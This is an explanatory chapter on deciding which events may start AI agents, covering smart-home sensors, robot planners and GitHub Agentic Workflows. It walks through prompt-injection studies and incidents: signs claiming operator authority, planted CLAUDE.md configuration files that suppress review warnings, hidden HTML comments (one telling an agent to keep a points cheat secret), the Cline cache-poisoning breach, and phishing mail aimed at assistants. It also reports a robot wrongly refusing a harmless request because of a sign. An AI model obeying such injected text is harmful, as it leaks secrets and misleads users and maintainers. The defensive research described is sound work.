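*Checking is Believing* (2018) describes three ways a device can guard against false sensor readings. It can take the reading again, compare it with readings from nearby sensors, or test it against a physical model of how the surroundings should behave. If a door sensor reports that the front door has opened but the motion sensor in the hall detects nothing, an agent should probably not start a run that assumes someone has come home.

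PEEVES, a system from 2019, applies this approach to smart homes. According to *IoTMonitor* (2022), the PEEVES data consist of events from 12 household devices and measurements from 48 sensors that can help confirm those events. *IoTMonitor* opens a time window when a device reports an event and discards the event if the expected sensor measurements don't arrive before the window closes.

Requiring matching readings from several sensors works best against a forged message, because the attacker would have to forge several consistent readings. It does little against a heater that warms the whole room, because every thermometer there would show the rise. A broken sensor can also make a real event look false. The requirement therefore reduces false alarms but causes more misses, as raising the threshold does in a wake-word detector.

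*Speaker verification* checks who is talking. Apple asks the owner to say five phrases, builds a statistical representation of the voice, and compares later speech with it. This prevents many activations by visitors and television characters. But Schönherr and colleagues note that manufacturers of smart speakers do not intend voice profiles as a security feature, because the profiles can be fooled by a similar voice or a recording. On the speakers they studied, the profiles personalised answers but did not restrict who could wake the device.

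A *liveness check* tests whether a voice comes from a person in the room or from a loudspeaker. The device might ask the speaker to say a randomly chosen phrase, which an old recording is unlikely to contain, or look for distortions that playback leaves in the sound. Speech synthesisers weaken the first method because they can produce the phrase on demand.

Amazon uses a different defence, a library of acoustic fingerprints that lets its speakers recognise known advertisements and stay inactive. When someone says "Alexa" on live television, Amazon's servers receive the same sound from many homes at once and signal the speakers to stop. This method depends on many homes sending the same sound, so it would miss a recording that an attacker plays outside a single house.

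The most reliable of these defences is a physical button. With push-to-talk, the device recognises speech only after someone presses the button, which neither a laser aimed at the microphone nor a recording can do. However, a press doesn't identify the person, who may be a guest, and the microphone may still pick up a television during the request. Requiring a button also removes hands-free use, which is why many people want a voice assistant. A sensible compromise might be to accept a wake word for weather requests but require a button press to unlock the door, and to limit the commands that the assistant can send to the lock.

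### Signs in front of a camera

Text that a camera picks up is usually a payload problem, because the run has often started for a good reason before the text appears. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) studied a robot arm whose task was to put a fruit in the blue basket out of three coloured ones. A vision-language model received the operator's command and a photograph of the table, and produced a plan. The researchers placed printed notes on the table and counted an attack as successful if the plan followed the note. The arm never moved, so the experiment tested only the planning.

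The researchers tried 20 hostile notes with three arrangements of the table and three wordings of the command, ten times each. The attacks succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. A friendly greeting or an ordinary-looking label never changed the plan. Notes that claimed to come from an operator or a safety system succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, depending on the command.

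More detailed commands didn't protect the robot. When the operator spelled out the sorting rule, the attack succeeded against Gemini 41.2% of the time, up from 21.3% with the simplest command. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that a stated rule gives the note something to overwrite.

In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's written reasoning mentioned the note. The success rate is therefore roughly the probability that the model mentions the note times the probability that it then complies. For GPT-4o, this is 35.1% × 76.7%, or about 27%. Qwen's model mentioned the note in 24.2% of trials and complied in 20.7% of those.

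The team then tested three defences, with these rates of successful attack:

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Second call to the model to check the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Covering all text before the model receives the image | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All three models are now old, and newer ones may resist such notes better. The defence in the last row depends less on the model, because text can't influence a model that never receives it. However, the software must find all the text, and a robot with this defence couldn't read a medicine label or a shelf number.

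*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes two trials with a real robot arm controlled by GPT-4o. In one, a user asked the agent to box a toy rabbit, and it went ahead despite a handwritten warning about wet paint beside the toy. In the other, a phrase in a nearby artwork led it to raise a safety alert and refuse a harmless request. With a filter that first checked whether the text was relevant to the task, the agent responded correctly in both cases. Two trials are too few to show how often the filter would work, but they show why a robot needs to tell useful signs from misleading ones.

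The same weakness affects other machines with cameras. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, used misleading signs against agents that land drones, drive cars and track objects from the air, and against a real robotic vehicle. They searched systematically for effective wording, which Samarakoon and colleagues did not, so the fruit-sorting success rates may understate what a determined attacker could achieve. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) reports tests of 12 models on images like those a wearable camera might capture. Injected text had the most effect when the model had to make a decision or give guidance, for example about which exit to take or whether stairs were safe.

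### Conditions that sensors can detect

Many everyday conditions are hard to use as triggers, even when the sensor readings can be trusted. In *Remind Me To Check The Stove Before I Leave The House*, Chan, Gharat and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns spoken-style requests into smart-home reminders. A language model writes a short program for each reminder, and the home runs it at regular intervals. The program takes in the time, the sensor readings, the resident's likely activity and a record of earlier states, and returns true or false. Because the model writes the program in advance, the check that triggers the reminder is ordinary code.

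A program can check some conditions with a single reading, such as whether the refrigerator door is open. Others require a sequence of readings. To detect that someone has forgotten food in the microwave, the program has to find that the microwave door opened, that power use rose and fell, and that the door then stayed shut for some minutes. The program infers from the delay that the food was forgotten, because no sensor measures this directly.

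"Before I leave" is harder because it refers to an event that has not happened yet. A door sensor can detect that someone is leaving, but not that they will leave in five minutes. The system therefore rejects "before" an activity as a condition unless it has an explicit signal to use instead. For the stove, the researchers give a program that sends the reminder when the front door opens while the stove is on. This is nearly too late, but it requires no prediction. The program would also send the reminder when the cook opens the door to collect a parcel, a false accept that a better sensor would not prevent.

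People's wording causes errors too. In the first study, 40 participants wrote 233 usable reminders, and the system produced correct code for 45.5% of them. In the microwave scenario, it got only 4 of 31 reminders right, often because it reacted to the word "microwave" and ignored the timing. After changes to the system, its accuracy rose to 76.7% in a second study with ten people. When participants in the first study chose their own reminders, 82 of 84 relied on a time of day, perhaps because people have learned to expect this from existing products.

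## Deciding which software events may start an agent

A software event usually reaches the harness as a structured record of the event's type, the account that caused it and the item it concerns. An activation gate can check these fields with ordinary code, which is far easier than recognizing a wake word in audio. But the record often comes with text that a stranger wrote, and checking the fields doesn't show how that text will affect a model.

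GitHub, a service where developers store and discuss code, has an example of such a gate. Each project has a *repository*, which holds its files and its *issues* (bug reports and requests). Anyone with an account can normally open an issue on a public repository. GitHub's automation system, Actions, runs *workflows* (lists of jobs) when events such as a new issue occur. In a newer product, GitHub Agentic Workflows, maintainers describe a job in plain language and an agent does it each time a chosen event occurs.

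GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes a *pre-activation job* that runs first and decides whether an event may start the agent. It checks the role of the account that caused the event, whether the workflow's deadline has passed, whether a search finds a reason to skip the run, and whether any command is in the right place. If any check fails, GitHub skips every later job and doesn't call the model. If they all pass, an *activation job* cleans the event's text, and then the agent starts.

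### Confirming where a notice came from

Services often report events to outside software by *webhook*, a message to a web address that the receiver has chosen. Anyone who learns the address can send messages to it too, so the receiver needs a way to recognise the genuine ones. Usually the service and the receiver share a secret key, and the service attaches a signature to each message:

signature = HMAC(key, message)

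HMAC is a standard function whose output nobody can feasibly compute without a secret key, which the sender and receiver share. The sender attaches the output to the message, and the receiver recomputes it and rejects the message if the two results differ. This blocks forged events and events altered in transit.

A signature doesn't stop a *replay*, in which an attacker captures a genuine message and sends it again, because the copy's signature is still valid. Many services therefore include the sending time in the signed part of each message, so that the receiver can reject old ones. This doesn't help if an attacker steals the key, because the attacker can then sign any message with a current time.

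Maintainers who use GitHub Agentic Workflows for events on GitHub don't have to check signatures, because GitHub both records the event and starts the workflow. Events from other services have to be relayed, and GitHub's *Frontmatter Reference* describes an experimental gateway that can accept them from issue trackers such as Jira and Linear. The gateway forwards only the item's address, the event type and the values that matched the workflow's filters, so the workflow has to fetch everything else through its own authenticated connection. A forged notice that got through could presumably send the agent to look at a real item, but it couldn't supply any text written by the forger.

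### Checking who caused the event

By default, GitHub lets an event start an agentic workflow only if it came from an account with the admin, maintainer or write role, so an issue opened by a stranger won't start one. Letting people in these roles start an agent usually adds little to their power because they can already change the project's code.

Pull requests get a further check. According to GitHub's *Triggers*, workflows ignore pull requests from *forks*, which are copies of the repository under other accounts, unless the maintainers list the forks they trust. The check compares repository ID numbers, so renaming a fork makes no difference.

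The role check lets through anything a trusted account does, even if an attacker has taken over the account. It also lets through events in which a trusted account acts on a stranger's text. *GitLost* (Levi, 2026) describes a test of a workflow that started whenever someone assigned an issue to a person. The agent read the issue and posted a reply, and it could also read the organisation's private repositories. Levi's team opened a public issue that looked like a routine request from a sales manager but also asked for a file from a private repository. After an automation assigned the issue, the agent posted the file's contents in a public comment.

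mcp.directory's *GitLost* (2026) reports that the researchers assigned the issue themselves. It also quotes critics who point out that the researchers had chosen to give the agent access to the private repository. The test therefore shows what such a setup allows and gives no indication of how common it is. But if a project's software assigned every new issue from an account that the gate trusts, any stranger could start a run by opening one.

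Maintainers can also require a person to approve each run before it starts. Unlike a role check, this lets the approver read a stranger's text first, but the project then needs someone available whenever an event arrives.

### Narrowing the events

A workflow needs only a few of the events that GitHub can report. An agent that labels new bug reports doesn't need to run when someone edits an old one. GitHub lets maintainers specify the event type, such as "opened", and for label events, the label names. A workflow that starts only when an issue receives the label "ready for agent" is in effect started manually, since outsiders can't normally add labels. Requiring the label stops the agent from running on every spam post and means someone has probably looked at the issue.

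An issue's text can still change after a maintainer has looked at it. GitHub offers a setting that locks the issue while a workflow runs, to prevent changes midway. The lock starts with the activation job, so the issue's author could still edit the text between the maintainer's last look and the start of the run.

Maintainers can also let people start an agent with a typed command, such as /code-review. GitHub accepts the command only if it is the first word of the comment or description, so quoting an earlier comment or explaining how the command works won't start a run by accident. The role check is still necessary because this rule doesn't restrict who can type the command.

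### Duplicates and loops

A service may send the same notice twice if it never receives confirmation that the first one arrived. The usual remedy is to give every notice a unique identifier and have the receiver ignore any notice whose identifier it has already handled. Without this, an agent might answer a customer or issue a refund twice.

Two genuine events can also require the same work. GitHub's *skip-if-match* setting runs a search before the agent starts and cancels the run if the search finds a set number of results or more (one by default). In GitHub's example, a daily workflow skips its run if an open issue has "[daily-report]" in its title. On a public repository, a stranger could presumably suppress the report by opening an issue with that text in the title. The search can also specify an author, which would prevent this.

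Loops are more dangerous because they can happen without an outsider. If an agent runs on every new issue and opens issues of its own, each run can trigger the next, much as agents on the AgentPanel forum can activate one another. GitHub's main protection, described in its *Rate Limiting Controls*, is that events from its own automation account don't trigger workflows, so an issue that an agentic workflow opens through this account doesn't start another run. A workflow that posts from a different account would need some other protection.

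Some workflows are meant to start others. If each run starts *m* more, then after *k* rounds the total number of runs is

1 + m + m² + … + m^k

If each run starts three more, five rounds bring the total to 364 runs, including the first. GitHub's default limit is one, both for assigning work to agents and for starting workflows, and it makes the software wait five or ten seconds between such operations. A limit of one prevents exponential growth, but a chain in which each run starts another can still continue indefinitely unless some other limit, such as a deadline, ends it.

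### Rate limits and repeated attempts

The checks so far treat each event separately, but an attacker can try again. The formula for the chance of a departure during a long run applies here too. If each hostile trigger succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^n

| Success rate per attempt (q) | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
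|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |

If a model resists 99% of attacks, an attacker who can start it 100 times will more likely than not succeed at least once.

Independence is a strong assumption. Sending the same text to the same model a hundred times may produce a hundred similar failures. Success rates may also differ between targets. Suppose half of all projects resist an attack completely, and 2% of attempts succeed against the other half. The average rate is still 1%, but after 100 attempts the chance of success against a randomly chosen project is about 43%, rather than the 63% the formula gives. But attackers learn from failures, so their later attempts may be better than their first. The formula is a rough guide to why a small q is not enough.

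A rate limit restricts n, the number of attempts. GitHub lets maintainers limit each user to between one and ten runs per window, and the window can last up to three hours. At five runs an hour, one account needs about 20 hours to make 100 attempts, which gives the maintainers time to notice. At the strictest setting, one run every three hours, it needs more than 12 days. An attacker with ten accounts needs a tenth as long.

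The rate limit exempts people with admin, maintain or write roles by default. The gate admits the same roles by default, so in a workflow that keeps both defaults, the limit applies to almost nobody. It starts to matter once the maintainers let outsiders trigger the agent.

Rate limits also control cost. By default, GitHub caps each run's spending on the model at 1,000 credits, or $10. An outsider who can start five runs an hour could cost the project up to $50 an hour, plus the workflow's computing time.

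Attackers can avoid a per-user limit by spreading their attempts over many projects. Owen (2026), in *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means*, relays a finding by the security firm Radware that someone made at least 83 malicious posts on 61 public repositories, an average of fewer than two each. Most were made within 43 minutes on September 1. The posts targeted ordinary scripts that paste text into commands, not agents, and Radware found evidence that the commands ran in two cases. The same approach would work against agents. If an attacker needs only one victim, n is the total number of attempts across all projects, which no single project can limit.

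An expiry date limits how long a forgotten workflow stays open to attack. GitHub's *stop-after* setting turns off the trigger at a fixed date or after a period such as 25 hours. GitHub's documentation is inconsistent about when the period begins. The *Triggers* page counts it from the last time the maintainers compiled the workflow (converted it to the form that GitHub runs), while the *Rate Limiting Controls* page counts it from the trigger. The first reading fits the setting's purpose better, since a period that restarted with every trigger would never turn the trigger off. Under that reading, recompiling the workflow for an unrelated reason also extends the deadline.

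### Cleaning the text

Once an event has passed the gate, GitHub's activation job changes the text that came with it:

| Change to the text | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|
| Puts code marks around @mentions | Notifying people by accident |
| Puts code marks around phrases such as "fixes #123" | Linking issues automatically |
| Replaces the angle brackets of HTML and XML tags with parentheses | Injection through tags |
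| Replaces web addresses outside a trusted list with "(redacted)" | Sending data to an attacker's site |
| Normalises look-alike characters | Disguised words and addresses |
| Cuts the text off at 0.5 MB or 65,000 lines | Oversized input |
| Removes control characters | Manipulating a terminal |

These changes take little compute, have predictable results, and stop several attacks on the software around the model. A diagram in *Security Architecture* labels the result "Safe for AI consumption", which is too strong, because none of the seven changes affects an instruction in plain English. Even an HTML comment, which people don't see on the web page, keeps all its words when its brackets become parentheses, so the model still receives it. Elsewhere in the same document, GitHub more accurately lists the cleaning only as protection against misuse of mentions and bot commands.

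A filter could instead look for wording that resembles an attack. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* argues that this only partly works, because attackers rephrase their instructions, split them across fields and surround them with harmless text. A stricter filter also blocks more honest posts.

### Filtering by author

GitHub's alternative is *integrity filtering*, which hides content from the agent according to who wrote it and whether a maintainer has endorsed it. Each item gets one of these levels, from most to least trusted:

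- *merged*: code that is part of the project's main version, whoever wrote it;
- *approved*: content from the project's owners, members and collaborators, and everything in a private repository;
- *unapproved*: content from past contributors and from people contributing to the project for the first time;
- *none*: content from anyone else.

The maintainers set a minimum level, and software between the agent and GitHub removes every item below it before the model receives the results of a tool call. GitHub sets the minimum to "approved" on public repositories by default and applies no minimum on private ones. Maintainers can add a label to raise a single item to "approved", add a different label to lower one, or block a user.

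The filter stops an attack that the role check misses. If a maintainer asks an agent to summarise a long discussion containing a stranger's hostile comment, the request passes the role check, but the filter removes the comment, however harmless its wording seems.

The filter has gaps. GitHub Next acknowledges that an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can post comments that the filter treats as approved. The filter would also treat a customer's email as approved if a maintainer pasted it into an issue. GitHub describes the filter as acting on the results of tool calls. If so, it would not cover text that a workflow copies straight from the trigger into the prompt, so the role check would have to. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that GitHub relies on later defences to limit the damage that hostile text can still do, including a firewall and a delay in which GitHub vets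 the agent's proposed changes.

The most serious gap is in work that requires reading strangers' posts. Sorting new bug reports is an obvious job for an agent, but the agent cannot do it if it sees only what the project's own members write. In GitHub's *Example*, a maintenance workflow lowers the minimum to "unapproved" so that the agent can see issues from contributors and first-time contributors. A maintainer could label each safe report by hand, but would have to read the reports first, which is much of the work the agent was supposed to save.

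### How many workflows have no effective gate

The checks above protect a project only if its maintainers use them. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines how often they do. The study mostly covers workflows that people assemble from reusable components, which GitHub calls *actions*, rather than the product with the pre-activation job.

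The researchers first collected 1,033 actions that GitHub's marketplace or their own searches had classed as AI-assisted. Only 21 of these (2%) offered an explicit way to control which users could start them. That percentage is somewhat misleading, partly because the researchers classified 301 of the actions as not using a language model. Also, one of the 21, Anthropic's claude-code-action, appears in 5,212 of the 13,392 workflows in the study, so the control is available in far more than 2% of workflows.

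Wang and colleagues then built a tool that traces text through a workflow, starting from the fields that an outsider can write, such as the title of an issue. In 881 workflows, the text could reach a model and from there a sensitive operation. In 362 of these, an effective check kept outsiders from starting the agent. The tool reported the other 519, and the researchers' manual review confirmed 496 as exploitable, or 3.7% of all the workflows. The review showed that hostile text could get through, but the study doesn't measure how often a model would follow it, which is q in the formula above.

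The tool looks for two patterns. In *prompt-to-agent* injection, an outsider's text enters the prompt of an agent, which may then use its tools to follow instructions in that text. In *prompt-to-script* injection, the text affects the model's answer, and an ordinary script later acts on that answer. OpenAI's Codex repository had both. Its workflow put each new issue's title and text into a prompt for the agent to choose labels, and its settings let any user start the agent. A second job then ran a command to apply the labels from the agent's answer.

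Prompt-to-script injection was much more common than prompt-to-agent injection, with 419 confirmed cases against 103 (26 had both). It is also easier to overlook, because the model needs no tools. A workflow template from GitHub used a model to summarise each new issue and pasted the summary between quotation marks in a shell command. A quotation mark inside the summary could end the text early, and the shell would run the rest as a command. GitHub corrected the template in February 2026, but 93 of the workflows that the tool reported still used the old version. In an example workflow from Google, a script checked that the labels in the model's answer were valid but not that the answer referred to the right issue, so text in one issue could change the labels on another. Google has since corrected the workflow.

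The researchers' counts make it possible to compare actions that offer control over who starts them with actions that don't:

| Action | Offers control over who starts it | Workflows using it | Confirmed cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude-code-action | Yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |
| codex-action | Yes | 492 | 14 | 3% |
| claude-code-base-action | No | 227 | 20 | 9% |
| run-gemini-cli | No | 244 | 31 | 13% |
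| ai-inference | No | 795 | 393 | 49% |

This pattern is what we would expect if the control works, though people use these actions for different jobs, and copies of the faulty template account for some of the cases in the last row. Another result supports the same conclusion. Of the 881 workflows with a dangerous path, 335 had an effective control that came with the action, and only 56 had one that the maintainers had added themselves. Whoever writes a reusable action therefore has more effect on security than the many people who use it, and a safe default protects even users who never think about it.

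Wang and colleagues don't count telling the model to ignore injection attempts as a control, because the same model also receives the attack. They recommend checking the user's permissions outside the model, and checking the model's answer against a fixed list before a script uses it. They also suggest putting only an issue's number in the prompt and letting the agent fetch the text with a restricted command. This protects less than the other measures because the agent still reads the stranger's words, but it keeps those words out of the maintainers' own instructions. On GitHub's agentic product, fetching the text with a tool should also make it subject to the author filter.

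### The Cline incident

Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) describes what happened when the company, which makes an open-source coding agent, left out several of these checks. On December 21, 2025, Cline added a workflow in which Claude sorted new issues. The workflow used claude-code-action, which has the lowest share of confirmed cases in the table, but Cline changed the setting that restricts who can start it. Any GitHub user could then start the agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run shell commands. Cline now calls this combination "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

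The workflow could read the repository and write to issues, but it couldn't change code. The weakness was a *cache*, a store of files that GitHub keeps so that later jobs don't have to download them again. All of a repository's workflows can use the cache, and Cline's issue workflow shared it with the workflow that published a new version of the software every night. An attacker who ran commands through the issue workflow could replace files in the cache. The nightly workflow, which held the credentials for publishing Cline's software, would then load those files and run the attacker's code.

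The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and reported it on January 1, 2026. In *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), he describes testing the attack on a copy of the repository, where the agent ran the planted command in every attempt. With q that close to 1, a single issue was enough, so a rate limit would have been useless. Only restricting who could start the agent, or what it could do, would have helped.

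Khan sent more messages in January and February but got no substantive reply before publishing the flaw on February 9. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. But it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which developers install its command-line program, so the exposed token stayed active. Cline had checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page didn't list the exposed one. On February 10, someone wrote to Khan anonymously, claiming to have working credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had replaced them all.

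At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used the token to publish an unauthorised version of the program. Cline published a corrected version at 11:23 a.m. The only change in the unauthorised version was that it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source project, on the user's computer. Cline found no malicious code and no sign that anyone had taken users' data. The attacker could have used the same token to publish a much more harmful version.

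It is not certain how the attacker obtained the token. Khan found failures in the nightly workflow between January 31 and February 3 that suggest someone had tampered with the cache. The issue workflow is the most obvious way in, but Khan could not confirm that the attacker used it.

Cline has removed its AI issue workflows and says any future ones will have read-only access and no shell. Its publishing workflows no longer use the cache, and it has stopped using long-lived tokens for npm. When it replaces a credential, it now tests that the old one no longer works.

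## Hostile instructions inside a genuine trigger

Cline's settings let strangers start its agent, but an attack can still get through when strangers are blocked. If a company's agent answers customers' email and a customer of ten years forwards it a scammer's message, the email correctly passes every check on the trigger because a real customer sent it. The scammer's text still ends up in the model's context.

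MITRE, a US nonprofit that catalogues attack techniques, has a category called *Triggered* for prompt injections set off by a user's action or an event in the victim's environment. The attacker finds out what makes the agent run, and the hostile text may already be hidden from the user somewhere in that environment when it runs. The attacker doesn't need to forge a trigger, because the victim will supply a genuine one that passes signature and role checks.

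### Attacks on real GitHub workflows

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven attacks on five workflows that use coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. For each test, the software creates a disposable GitHub repository, installs the workflow, and opens a pull request or issue containing hostile text. The workflows start automatically for outsiders' contributions, without a maintainer's approval, and GitHub runs the agent as it would for any project. The software then checks the outcome, such as whether a secret appeared in a public comment, and deletes the repository.

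Not every attack applies to every workflow, which left 23 combinations to test. Of these, 15 succeeded with at least one model, and every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one attack that the researchers rated highly severe. Some attacks tried to steal credentials, and others tried to get a flawed change past the reviewing agent. Another, which cost the attacker nothing, ran up the project's bill with a description of the maximum length. The project paid $1.11 when the model complied and $0.32 when it refused.

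The results depend on the setup. Google's workflow normally withholds a repository's secrets from outsiders' pull requests, but the researchers switched it to a documented setting that makes the secrets available. They also ran each attack only five times per model. The five runs always had the same outcome, but five successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 57%, and five failures with a rate as high as 43%.

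### Why configuration files were more dangerous

An attacker can put instructions in a pull request's description or in the files it would add or change. The files turned out to be much more dangerous because of how coding agents load their configuration.

Many of these agents look for a file in which a project's owners explain how the agent should work, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code or AGENTS.md for Codex. To review a pull request, a workflow copies the proposed version of the project to the machine where the agent runs. If that version includes a new instruction file, the harness loads it as the owners' instructions before the agent reads the pull request's description. An outsider can therefore give the agent standing instructions by opening a pull request, even if nobody accepts it.

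The table shows how many attacks succeeded against each model, leaving out the billing attack and Cline's workflow.

| Model | In a description or issue | In a configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
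| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models resisted every attack in a description or issue, but seven followed both configuration-file attacks. The wording made little difference. The researchers had a model reword two of the attacks ten times each for a configuration file and for a description, then ran them against Claude Sonnet 4.5. All 20 configuration-file versions worked, and all 20 description versions failed.

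In one of the configuration-file attacks, the pull request adds security code with a deliberate flaw, and the attacker writes in its configuration file that a separate team checks code of that kind. Claude reported the flaw when the configuration file was absent, but described the flawed part as handled appropriately when the file was present. Restricting the agent's tools can't prevent this attack, because the agent does harm by omitting a warning, not by misusing a tool.

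Isbarov and colleagues attribute the difference to the harness. A model can refuse an instruction in a description, but once the harness has loaded an outsider's file as the owners' own, the model has no way to identify its author. This explanation is mostly convincing, but Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both attacks under the same conditions, perhaps because the instructions themselves looked suspicious. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the study, followed the instructions in both. All of these models now have successors, and two attacks per model are too few to justify assuming that the successors are safe.

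The weakness extends beyond GitHub. The researchers tried two of the attacks on GitLab and Hugging Face, which also host shared code, and both attacks worked through the configuration file in all five runs on each platform. On Hugging Face, stealing a token through the description also worked every time, although the same text had failed on GitHub and GitLab.

### What simulated tests miss

Researchers often test agents in simulators, which return invented results for the agent's tool calls. Simulators are cheaper and safer than real software, but tests in them can give the wrong result. Isbarov and colleagues tested 69 combinations of attack, model and task on GitHub, where 14 succeeded and 55 failed. They also ran their attacks in three simulators and compared the results with those from GitHub.

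AgentDojo, the best of the three at finding real attacks, missed ten of the 14 that succeeded (71.4%) and predicted success for eight of the 55 that failed. InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted failure every time, so they missed all 14. Despite detecting none of the successful attacks, they agreed with the real results more often than AgentDojo did (79.7% of cases compared with 73.9%), because 55 of the 69 attacks failed.

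The simulators missed attacks because they lacked details of GitHub's machines. When GitHub's standard software copies a project for the agent, it can leave an access token in a settings file. An agent that obeys an instruction to read that file on GitHub gets a working token. In a simulator the file doesn't exist, so the agent gets nothing back and the simulator records a failed attack.

Details of how GitHub works can also block an attack. In one case, hostile text in an error log led Claude to move a project's release label to unreviewed code. The attack worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account. From an outsider's account, the agent never started, because GitHub leaves blank a field that the workflow's gate requires. A simulator would have wrongly reported a serious vulnerability to attacks by outsiders.

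The 71.4% figure is imprecise because it is based on only 14 successful attacks (95% confidence interval 45% to 88%). Isbarov and colleagues acknowledge that these simulators weren't designed for GitHub workflows. But a developer who relies on a simulator's score is in effect assuming that the details it omits don't matter, when here they determined the outcome.

### Approving a run or refusing it

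Isbarov and colleagues point out that when a maintainer has to approve each outsider's run, withholding approval blocks every attack in their study because the agent never runs, but the contributor then gets no automated review. If the maintainer approves the run, the agent is vulnerable again, because approval doesn't clean the text or restrict the agent. The researchers therefore treat approval as a different kind of service and don't score it as a defence.

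Approval changes nothing inside the run, but it can reduce the number of attacks that reach the agent. If the approver recognises a fraction *r* of hostile pull requests, and an attack would otherwise succeed with probability *q*, its chance of success falls to (1 − *r*)*q*. A maintainer who reads each change might notice an unexpected CLAUDE.md in the list of files, but *r* will be close to zero if the maintainer uses the agent to avoid reading the changes.

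The researchers also measured automatic defences, using nine attacks that arrive by pull request and five ordinary reviews.

| Defence | Attacks that still succeed | Ordinary reviews that still work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Not saving the access token to disk | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Restricting the agent's tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Removing Markdown files, including CLAUDE.md | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
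| The token, tool and Markdown defences together | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Running only for trusted authors | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| All four defences | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |

Not saving the token takes one line in the workflow and had no downside in these tests, so every project should do it. The author filter resembles the role check that GitHub's agentic workflows use by default. It stopped all nine attacks because it skips review of work from anyone outside the trusted list, and all nine came from outsiders. A maintainer who withholds approval achieves much the same thing. The filter wouldn't stop a hostile configuration file that the project had already accepted.

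### Hidden text on GitHub

Even a careful approver can miss text that GitHub doesn't display, such as an HTML comment. Most agents receive the raw text, so they can read what the approver didn't see.

In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) measured how often people use hidden text to address AI. They searched about 145 million issues, pull requests, comments and README files (project introductions), mostly from the year to September 2026. Outside the READMEs, 4.9 million items contained hidden text. They used language models to narrow these to 13,141, but 60% of those contained only text that GitHub had copied from a project's own template. They reviewed the other 5,251 by hand and kept 2,281. Only 32 of 1,019 items that the models had labelled as attacks were actually attacks.

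| Purpose of the hidden text | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | 67% |
| Steering what an agent writes, such as its language or tone | 374 | 16% |
| Restricting, identifying or trapping contributors' agents | 345 | 15% |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 | 2% |

The 43 attacks amount to about one in 3.3 million items. Four of the READMEs also contained attacks. Of the 43, 19 were attempts to steal secrets, 16 were attempts to use the agent for an unrelated task, and eight were attempts to forge its verdict, for example by telling an issue-sorting agent that someone had already approved the issue. Eleven of the 16 were instructions from one account to star its repositories.

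One attack shows how a trusted program can deliver a stranger's text. The owner of a small game has a coding agent implement players' suggestions, which a bot files as GitHub issues. A player suggested a new command, and the issue included hidden instructions for the agent to award that player a million points whenever anyone used the command, and to keep this secret during review. A gate that accepted only issues from the bot's account would have let this one through, because the bot was genuine and working as intended.

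The largest category, which Nakibly and Babo call *orchestration*, rose from 1.9 to 10.1 items per million new issues and pull requests between June and September 2026. In one project, an agent claims an issue by posting a hidden note, then waits eight seconds and rereads the thread. The agent that claimed the issue first does the work.

These notes are harmless in themselves, but anyone who can comment can type one. Nakibly and Babo found 47 notes in ten projects that record an approval, readiness to merge or a bypassed check. If the software reading these notes doesn't verify who wrote them, an outsider could approve a change by posting an imitation. The researchers didn't test whether the software does verify this, and they found no attack that copied a project's real notes. Attackers have had little time to learn these formats, though, and the notes are public.

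### Hidden instructions in phishing email

Attackers have also begun to write instructions for the AI assistants that summarise people's email. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports on a campaign that the security company Barracuda described in October. The email Barracuda analysed looked like internal correspondence, with the same address for sender and recipient, and had a good spam score. It contained a password-protected attachment to tempt the recipient and hidden instructions for their AI assistant. If the recipient overlooked the email, those instructions could make the assistant present it as legitimate or urgent.

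Here the assistant only has to write the summary its user wanted. The user then opens the attachment, reassured by a summary from their own software. Requiring approval before the assistant sends email or makes payments wouldn't prevent this, because the user carries out the harmful step. In another example from Barracuda, an invoice contained hidden instructions for the assistant to list an urgent change to a supplier's payment details. An employee who trusted that list might send money to the attacker.

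Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was, so there is no rate to compare with the one for GitHub.

### What the low rate implies

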